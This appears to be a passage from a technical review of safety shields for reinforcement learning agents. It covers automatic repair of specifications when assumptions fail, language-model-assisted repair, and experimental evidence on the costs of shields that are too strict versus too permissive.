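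PICK may be most valuable when every candidate is wrong. Prasad and colleagues tested this with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. In one task, none of the four patterns for a calendar date was correct. Only 26% of participants who read the patterns noticed, compared with 66% to 70% of those who judged examples. In another study, on access rules for documents and computers, PICK's users were two to four times as likely to end up with no rule as people who chose directly. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and treat it as a lead for further work. For safety, though, ending up with no rule is better than accepting a wrong one, because the person knows that something went wrong.

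PICK selects traces on which the candidates disagree. If all of them omit the 60-degree limit, they won't disagree over temperature, so PICK may never show a run with scalding water. Even if it did, a reviewer who sees only the level and the valve couldn't tell that the water was too hot.

### SpecRepair

Once engineers know what is wrong, they can correct the formula by hand. A shield already in operation may not be able to wait for them. The adaptive shield of Georgescu and colleagues, which kept the mine pump and the Seaquest submarine safe after an assumption failed, relies on an automatic procedure called SpecRepair. They adapted it from a method that Buckworth and others published in 2023. It uses two programs: a learner, which proposes weaker formulas, and a synthesis tool, which tests them. With A for the assumptions and G for the guarantees, it works like this:

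1. **Detect the violation.** Monitoring software compares every observation with the assumptions. When high water and methane occur together, it pauses the agent and saves the sequence of events so far, τ.
2. **Weaken the assumptions.** The learner looks for weaker assumptions A′ that permit τ. For the mine pump, it drops the assumption that the two never coincide.
3. **Check realizability.** The synthesis tool tests whether the agent can still meet all the guarantees under A′. If it can, the procedure goes straight to step 5.
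4. **Weaken the guarantees.** If it can't, the synthesis tool produces an environment strategy that defeats the agent. The learner weakens the guarantees until this strategy no longer causes a violation, and the two programs repeat the exchange if another strategy still succeeds. For the pump, G(highwater → X pump) becomes G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).
5. **Recompute the shield.** The synthesis tool calculates the new winning region.

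The procedure also writes a log of what it removed or weakened, which engineers can read afterwards.

Georgescu and colleagues prove a soundness theorem. If the original specification was realizable and τ violates its assumptions, the repaired specification has four properties:

- The new assumptions permit τ.
- The new specification is realizable.
- Every behaviour that satisfied the old assumptions satisfies the new ones.
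- Every behaviour that satisfied the old guarantees satisfies the new ones.

They add a corollary that the agent's current state lies in the new winning region, so the agent can't be stuck after the repair. This doesn't follow from the four properties. A realizable specification has a winning strategy from the initial state, but the agent has been acting under the old shield and may already have made a move that the new one would forbid. For example, if a submarine is at the bottom with 24 units of oxygen when consumption doubles, the oxygen rule is still realizable from the surface but not from the submarine's current state.

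### What a repair may give away

The theorem does little to ensure that a repair is good. Georgescu and colleagues (2026) point out that replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" would also be a valid repair. SpecRepair tries smaller changes first, but Georgescu and colleagues show that the method it builds on can still weaken a specification too much.

Their example is an arbiter, a circuit that lets two devices take turns on a shared connection. It must eventually grant each request, must never grant access to both devices at once, and must not grant access while the connection is locked. The specification assumes that nobody ever locks the connection. After a lock occurred, the older method dropped both this assumption and the ban on granting access during a lock. It had stopped at the first solution it found and searched too few kinds of weaker assumption.

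Georgescu and colleagues propose two assumptions that would keep all the guarantees:

| New assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GF unlocked | The connection is unlocked again and again |
| G(granted → unlocked) | The connection is never locked while a device has access |

With the first assumption, the arbiter can wait. The second, "if granted, then unlocked", has a flaw that the paper doesn't mention. It is logically equivalent to the guarantee "if locked, then not granted", so the specification would assume what the arbiter is supposed to ensure. Suppose the connection stays locked while a device keeps asking for access. An arbiter that never grants access breaks the guarantee about requests, while the assumption remains true. Its only alternative is to grant access during the lock, which breaks both the ban and the assumption. The specification is then realizable only if the broken assumption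 excuses the arbiter. This is the same loophole as in the example of the coach who injures a player, so engineers should test repaired specifications for well-separation too.

The 2026 paper also gives rules for choosing between repairs. If two repairs have the same assumptions, the one with stronger guarantees is better. If they have the same guarantees, the one with stronger assumptions is better, contrary to Acar and Goldweber's advice to assume as little as possible. Georgescu and colleagues argue that one observation reveals little about the environment, so a large change to the assumptions may go in the wrong direction. A second unexpected observation could then force the algorithm to weaken a guarantee that a more cautious first step would have preserved. But strong assumptions are more likely to fail again, and whenever they fail, the current shield guarantees nothing.

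When two repairs weaken different guarantees, the rules leave the choice to people, as with the mine pump's two rules. If a repair is to happen automatically in the middle of a shift, people must make that choice in advance. *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (2025) suggests one way they might do this. Designers would state a desired property and a weaker, critical one, and the algorithm would look for a property between the two. For the mine, the critical property would include the ban on pumping in methane, so no repair could remove it.

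The theorem's last property means that SpecRepair never adds or tightens a guarantee, so it can't supply a missing rule. It can still make a shield stricter by weakening an assumption, as it did in Seaquest. It also has no step that restores a weakened guarantee. If a faulty sensor reports methane and high water together when there is no methane, SpecRepair weakens the rule as if the report were true, and the weaker rule stays in force after somebody replaces the sensor.

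### Repair by language models

Language models can propose repairs that a fixed search would not consider. *INPROVF* (2025) applies such models to robot controllers whose assumptions have failed, and describes the robot's strategy in ordinary language as well as in logic. LTLGUARD prompts models to resolve contradictions between formulas. Its models have 4 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers.

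Large reasoning models can also help with synthesis itself. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), they try to write a circuit that satisfies an LTL formula, and a model checker tests each attempt and returns any counterexample. The test set contains 1,586 specifications from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. For 709 of them, the competition's data didn't include whether a solution exists, so even checking realizability can be hard for unrestricted LTL.

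A formal check on the model's answer can confirm that the contradiction is gone, but the model may have removed it by weakening the wrong rule. If the model resolved the mine pump's conflict by allowing the pump to run in methane whenever the water is high, the result would be consistent and realizable. An engineer can catch this by comparing the old and new formulas the way PICK compares candidates, because one trace would show the pump starting when methane is present.

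## Which error costs a learning agent more

Whether it is worse for a shield to allow too much or to forbid too much depends on what one counts as a cost. At least five measures matter for a learning agent, and they can point in different directions:

| Measure | Shield too permissive | Shield too restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Harm during training | The agent tries harmful actions at random, even if they earn nothing | Usually less, unless the agent gets stuck in a dangerous place |
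| Harm in use | Continues if the harmful action pays | The same as in training |
| Best achievable reward | Never lower than under the intended rule | Never higher than under the intended rule |
| Learning speed | More actions to try, and accidents cut runs short | Fewer actions to try, but useful ones may be missing |
| Time until somebody notices | Often not before an accident | At once if the agent stops, perhaps never if it only takes a detour |

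### A simple cost comparison

Suppose a missing rule leads to an accident in a fraction p of runs, and each accident costs H. A rule that is too strict costs v per run in lost time or output. The missing rule costs more per run on average if pH > v. If p is 1 in 10,000, H is $100,000 and v is $2, the missing rule costs $10 per run and the strict rule costs $2.

The total loss also depends on how long each error lasts. Suppose only an accident reveals a missing rule, and engineers add the rule immediately afterwards. If each run has probability p of an accident and an accident causes a loss of H, the expected loss over T runs is (1 − (1 − p)ᵀ)·H, which never exceeds H. If an overly strict rule causes a loss of v per run and nobody notices it, the total loss is T·v, which grows without limit as T increases.

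| Runs | Missing rule, added after the first accident | Strict rule that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $9,500 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | $63,200 | $20,000 |
| 50,000 | $99,300 | $100,000 |
| 200,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The strict rule becomes the more expensive error after about 50,000 runs. If someone corrects it after 400 runs, it costs only $800, and the missing rule costs more in every row.

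A strict rule can also do harm by getting the agent stuck. If this happens in a fraction q of runs and costs S each time, the strict rule costs v + qS per run. With v at $2, q at 1 in 1,000 and S at $20,000, the strict rule costs $22 per run, more than twice the cost of the missing rule.

The comparison measures injuries and lost output on the same scale, which some designers will refuse to do. They can treat H as so large that the missing rule is always worse than the strict one, but only if the strict rule never injures anyone.

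### Shields of different strictness

Experiments can supply some of these quantities, although nearly all of them vary the risk limit or the environment model and leave the formula unchanged. For example, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests risk limits of 0%, 3% and 5% on a drone task. Agents with the 3% and 5% shields learned faster and earned more reward than the agents with the zero-risk shield or no shield. Violations fell as the limit became stricter, so the zero-risk shield was the safest.

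A stricter shield reduces an agent's reward only if it blocks actions that the best policy needs. In the review's other drone task, where a second drone is modeled as trying to cause a collision, a zero-risk shield did not reduce the agent's reward. The shielded agent never collided and learned the delivery route in a fraction of the time that the unshielded agent needed to reach a similar reward. In the lava grid of Pranger and Könighofer, agents earned a high reward early in training whether the shield's limit was 1% or 0.1%.

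In some tasks, an overly cautious shield can make an agent lose. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested shields in a two-player version of the game Snake, where a snake loses if it crashes or if its opponent finishes eating its own apples first. In training, an agent whose shield blocked any action with more than a 1% risk of collision earned slightly less reward than one whose shield allowed risks of up to 50%. The stricter shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to win. Both agents still earned more reward than an unshielded one.

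Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to varying the rule itself. They kept the risk limit at 5% and changed the shield's horizon. "Safe for the next 200 steps" is a stronger requirement than "safe for the next 6". In one of their environments, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The last column of the table divides the reward lost since the row above by the fall in the accident rate:

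| Horizon | Reward | Unsafe episodes | Reward given up per accident avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 24.61 | 47.1% | – |
| 25 steps | 22.16 | 21.5% | 10 |
| 50 steps | 19.36 | 13.2% | 34 |
| 100 steps | 8.27 | 4.0% | 121 |
| 200 steps | 1.24 | 1.5% | 281 |

The agent gives up few points to prevent the first accidents but many to prevent the last ones. If an accident is as bad as losing 50 points, a horizon of 50 steps is the best in the table, and a longer one loses more points than it saves by preventing accidents. If an accident is as bad as losing 500 points, the longest horizon is best.

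The change was abrupt in another environment, where the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a small risk at every step. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agents took the risky road, earned a reward of 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. With horizons of 100 steps or more, they took the safe road, earned 5.12 and had no accidents. Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 75 steps made the agents no safer. In the remaining three environments, the accident rate varied by less than two percentage points across all horizons.

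The same study shows how much an overly pessimistic model can reduce an agent's reward. Brorholt and colleagues' shields estimate the transition probabilities from the agent's experience and by default assume the worst values that fit the data. For comparison, the researchers computed a shield from the true probabilities. Near the gravity well, agents with that shield earned 19.86 and had accidents in 4.5% of episodes. With the estimated probabilities and the same horizon of 100 steps, agents earned 8.27, which is 58% less, and had accidents in 4.0% of episodes, or one fewer in every 200.

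### Failed runs and stuck runs

A strict shield may also leave the agent with no allowed action. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, counted how often this happened to agents that can't be sure where they are. Their shields allow an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability, given everything the agent has observed. A cautious shield calculates this probability over a range of perception error rates that covers every rate consistent with the limited data, then uses the lowest probability. A looser shield uses a single best estimate of the error rates.

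Every simulated run ended in one of three ways: the agent failed, the shield blocked every action (stuck), or neither happened within the time limit (safe). The table shows each shield at the threshold that gave it the fewest failures. In the obstacle task, a robot must avoid certain grid cells, and its sensors distinguish only three kinds of situation. In the other task, an aircraft must stay near the centre line of a runway.

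| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Cautious | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Obstacles | Looser | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Runway | Cautious | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Runway | Looser | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |

In 100 runs among obstacles, the cautious shield prevents 10 failures and causes 28 more stuck runs. It is the better choice if a failure is more than 2.8 times as bad as a stuck run. That is probably true for a robot that waits for a technician, but it may not be for one that stops on a railway crossing. On the runway, the cautious shield prevents 10 failures and causes only 6 more stuck runs, so it is better even if a failure and a stuck run are equally bad. If the perception errors there are the worst consistent with the data, a failure has to be about twice as bad as a stuck run for the cautious shield to be better.

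The results also depend on what the designers optimise. When Scarbro and Mangal chose the thresholds to maximise the number of safe runs rather than minimise failures, the looser shields usually did better than the cautious one on both tasks.

The trade-off was most extreme in a third task, in which a robot must avoid obstacles and not run out of fuel. A simple shield that considers only the latest observation kept about 97% of runs safe, and none got stuck. A stricter shield prevented every failure by getting the robot stuck in every run. The stricter shield is better only if a failure is more than 30 times as bad as a stuck run. In a fourth task, balancing a pole on a cart, the observations almost reveal the true state. Every shield kept 97% to 99% of those runs safe, and the stricter shields had no drawback.

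All shields within each task used the same safety rule, so these differences come from the perception model and the threshold. Scarbro and Mangal also ended each run when the agent got stuck. A real aircraft would still be on the runway, so their results leave out any later harm from the strict shield.

### How a strict shield can speed up learning

A strict shield can help an agent that would otherwise rarely succeed. In the original experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents always did at least as well as unshielded ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies the effect in six tasks where agents see only part of their surroundings and earn most of their reward at the end. Its shields forbid every action that carries any risk of disaster.

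In one task, an agent has to leave a maze full of traps. If it moves at random without a shield, it falls into a trap after about 12 steps. With the shield it can't fall into one, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it can learn from success from the start. In another task, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal only from 1% to 8%, so learning remained slow.

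An agent can also become too cautious without a shield. In one task, an agent gains 1,000 points for crossing a grid and loses 1,000 if patrolling robots catch it. An agent without a shield learned to stay in a corner that the robots never reach. It lost 1 point per step and finished with −100, while the best policy would have earned 991. Designers who replace a shield with a large penalty may get the same excessive caution they wanted to avoid.

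Carr and colleagues suggest that designers can use an overly strict shield at the beginning and then phase it out. They switched the shield off after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or by applying it with a gradually falling probability. The table gives the average number of violations over the six tasks:

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
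| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Removing the shield gradually worked far better than removing it suddenly. Some of the difference during learning must come from the shield still blocking actions part of the time, but that can't explain the low number after learning if the shield was fully off by then.

These results depend on the goal staying reachable and the agent having enough time. The shields also kept the agent out of dead ends, so it could always still reach the goal. With a shield that blocks the only path to the goal, as in the office corridor, the agent would have learned nothing useful. In one task, a rover has to cross a grid before its battery runs out, and the shield sends it back to a charging station whenever it might otherwise get stranded. When episodes were very short, the unshielded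 rover often reached its destination by risking getting stranded, while the shielded one kept returning to charge and ran out of time. This disadvantage faded as episodes became longer.

Carr and colleagues also compared their strict shields with no shield, not with looser ones, so their results show only that a strict shield can be better than none. In the windy drone task, where strict shields were compared with both looser shields and no shield, the agents with looser shields learned fastest.

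The Snake experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* cast doubt on whether a shield should be removed at all. The paper reports how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training. In the shielded games, every agent had the same shield, with a 1% limit.

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
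| 1% limit, with a penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| 50% limit, with a penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

After the shield was removed, the agents trained with one did worse than the agent trained without one. Penalizing blocked actions narrowed the gap, more so with the strict shield, but didn't close it. The researchers suspect that agents find it harder to learn from a penalty for an action that might later lead to a collision than from the collision itself.

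The two studies found opposite effects from suddenly removing the shield. Carr and colleagues' agents had about half as many violations afterwards as agents that never had a shield, while the Snake agents had more than their unshielded counterpart. One possible reason is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was removed, and the Snake agents didn't. Another is that the unshielded Snake agent learned its task well, so a shield could do less to improve training.

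### Changing a shield during training

Correcting a shield that is too strict or too loose can temporarily lower the agent's reward. Brorholt and colleagues' shields start with almost no data, so at first nearly every action looks too risky and the shield falls back on the least risky ones. After 1,000 episodes, the software recomputes the shield from the agent's experience. In three of the five environments, the agent's reward dropped at this point because the new shield allowed different actions and the agent had to adapt. The reward later recovered.

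Frequent corrections to the shield can prevent the agent from adapting. In a task where an ant must walk around a predator, agents whose shield changed every 250 episodes ended with a reward of −10.74 and had accidents in 9.7% of episodes. When the shield changed every 1,500 episodes, they earned 6.17 and had accidents in 3.7%. The best interval varied by task. In one with several goals and hidden sinkholes, changing the shield every 500 episodes led to the highest reward.

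A shield that is too strict can also block the experience that would correct it. Brorholt and colleagues note that their shield can't distinguish actions known to be risky from actions the agent has hardly tried. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores, which happens on 5% of steps. When they applied the shield during exploration too, agents in two environments never discovered the better routes. A shield that is too loose lets the agent try the dangerous action, and the resulting accidents provide the data needed to correct the shield.

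Excessive caution didn't guarantee safety. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, agents whose shields assumed the worst had accidents in about 8% of episodes, compared with 5.2% for agents with one of the less pessimistic shields. The agents with the pessimistic shield had found a mediocre route early. Because they had more data about that route than about any other, the shield rated it relatively safe and kept them on it.

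*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) proposes one shield for training and another for permanent use. The permanent shield treats every transition missing from the learned model as a violation. In training, this shield would stop the agent from exploring. Designers who follow this advice accept more harm during training in return for less harm in use, which makes sense only if the agent trains in a simulator or somewhere accidents are minor.

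### Does lost reward reveal a strict rule?

A common argument for erring on the strict side is that lost reward reveals a strict rule, while a missing rule goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. Statistics partly support this. If a strict rule lowers the average reward by a fifth of the standard deviation between runs, engineers comparing two shields need about 400 runs with each to detect the difference reliably. If a missing rule causes an accident in 1 of 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident.

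The reward is also a poor indicator of missing rules. When Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield to their Atari agents, the agents' scores rose only marginally, so an engineer who looked only at the scores would hardly notice if the shield were missing. The researchers offer this small gain as a reason training hadn't already removed the violations.

Gaps do show up in the reward if accidents are expensive for the agent. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, trained a forklift in a simulated warehouse where a collision cost 500 points. They shielded only some of the crossings, starting with those near the busy exit:

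| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Share of runs won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Here a gap in the shield's coverage was obvious from the score because the designers had thought of collisions and put them into the reward. If they forget a danger altogether, it will be missing from both the shield and the reward.

Engineers can see lost reward only if they know what the agent could have earned, and this is the weak point of the argument. Near the gravity well, the agent with the pessimistic shield lost more than half of its possible reward, but Brorholt and colleagues know this only because they had the true probabilities. Engineers without them would see a reward of 8.27 and have nothing to compare it with. The unshielded agent earned 30.35, but it had accidents in 99.2% of episodes, so its reward is a poor guide to what a safe agent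 could earn.

Comparing a shielded agent with an unshielded one can make a strict rule look good. If the shield speeds up learning, as in Carr and colleagues' maze, the shielded agent earns more reward, and nobody has a reason to ask whether a slightly looser shield would have done better still. The override rate may not reveal the problem either, as in the office corridor. A strict rule is easy to notice when it stops the agent completely, but if it only causes a detour, someone has to test a looser shield to find out.

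Jansen and colleagues suggest automating part of this test. When the agent stops making progress, their software slightly loosens the shield's threshold, then restores it when progress resumes. This can free a stuck agent, but it doesn't detect detours, because an agent on a detour still makes progress. It can also loosen the shield at the wrong moment. A drone that circles in front of a storm makes no progress because every route is dangerous, and a looser shield would let it fly into the storm.

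### When stopping is dangerous

Erring on the strict side is safe only if a blocked agent does no harm. In some tasks, such as flying an aircraft or merging into fast traffic, doing nothing is itself risky. In others, the harm falls on people the designers didn't have in mind. In 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of its crews, sometimes by stopping in the road. Nothing public indicates that those cars used a shield synthesized from a formula, but a shield that makes a car stop in any uncertain situation could cause the same problem.

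A formula can include this danger if the designers think of it, for example with a rule that the car must not block an emergency vehicle. The two rules may then conflict, as in the mine pump, and the designers have to decide which takes priority. Leaving out the second rule avoids the conflict but makes the specification too permissive, so the same shield can forbid safe movements and also let the car stand still when that is dangerous.

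### When people switch the shield off

People may also loosen or disable a safeguard that keeps interrupting their work. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software suppressed hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency. Uber's developers had added this delay out of concern about false alarms. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving. This too is an analogy, because the braking systems were not synthesized shields, but it shows developers weakening a safeguard because it might intervene too often. An overly strict shield could prompt the same reaction.

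The cost comparison can include the chance that operators react to the strict rule by switching the shield off. Suppose the strict rule still costs $2 per run, and an agent without any shield has an accident in 1 of 500 runs. At $100,000 per accident, running without a shield costs $200 per run. A 5% chance that operators switch the shield off therefore adds an expected $10 per run. The strict rule then costs $12 per run, more than the $10 for the missing rule, even though the agent never gets stuck.

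Switching a shield off may harm a learning agent more than an ordinary controller, which behaves no worse without a safeguard than it did before the safeguard was installed. The Snake agent trained under the strict shield failed to win 302 of 1,000 games without it, compared with 130 for the agent trained without a shield. Operators who judge the shield-trained agent by its record with the shield on would expect it to fail to win only about 94.

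None of these experiments involved human operators, so the 5% is only an illustration, and the real figure probably varies with how often the shield interferes. Designers can reduce the damage by letting operators suspend a single rule instead of the whole shield. In the office corridor, someone tired of waiting for files could then suspend the fire-door rule, but the robot would still not be allowed to move while a person is within reach.
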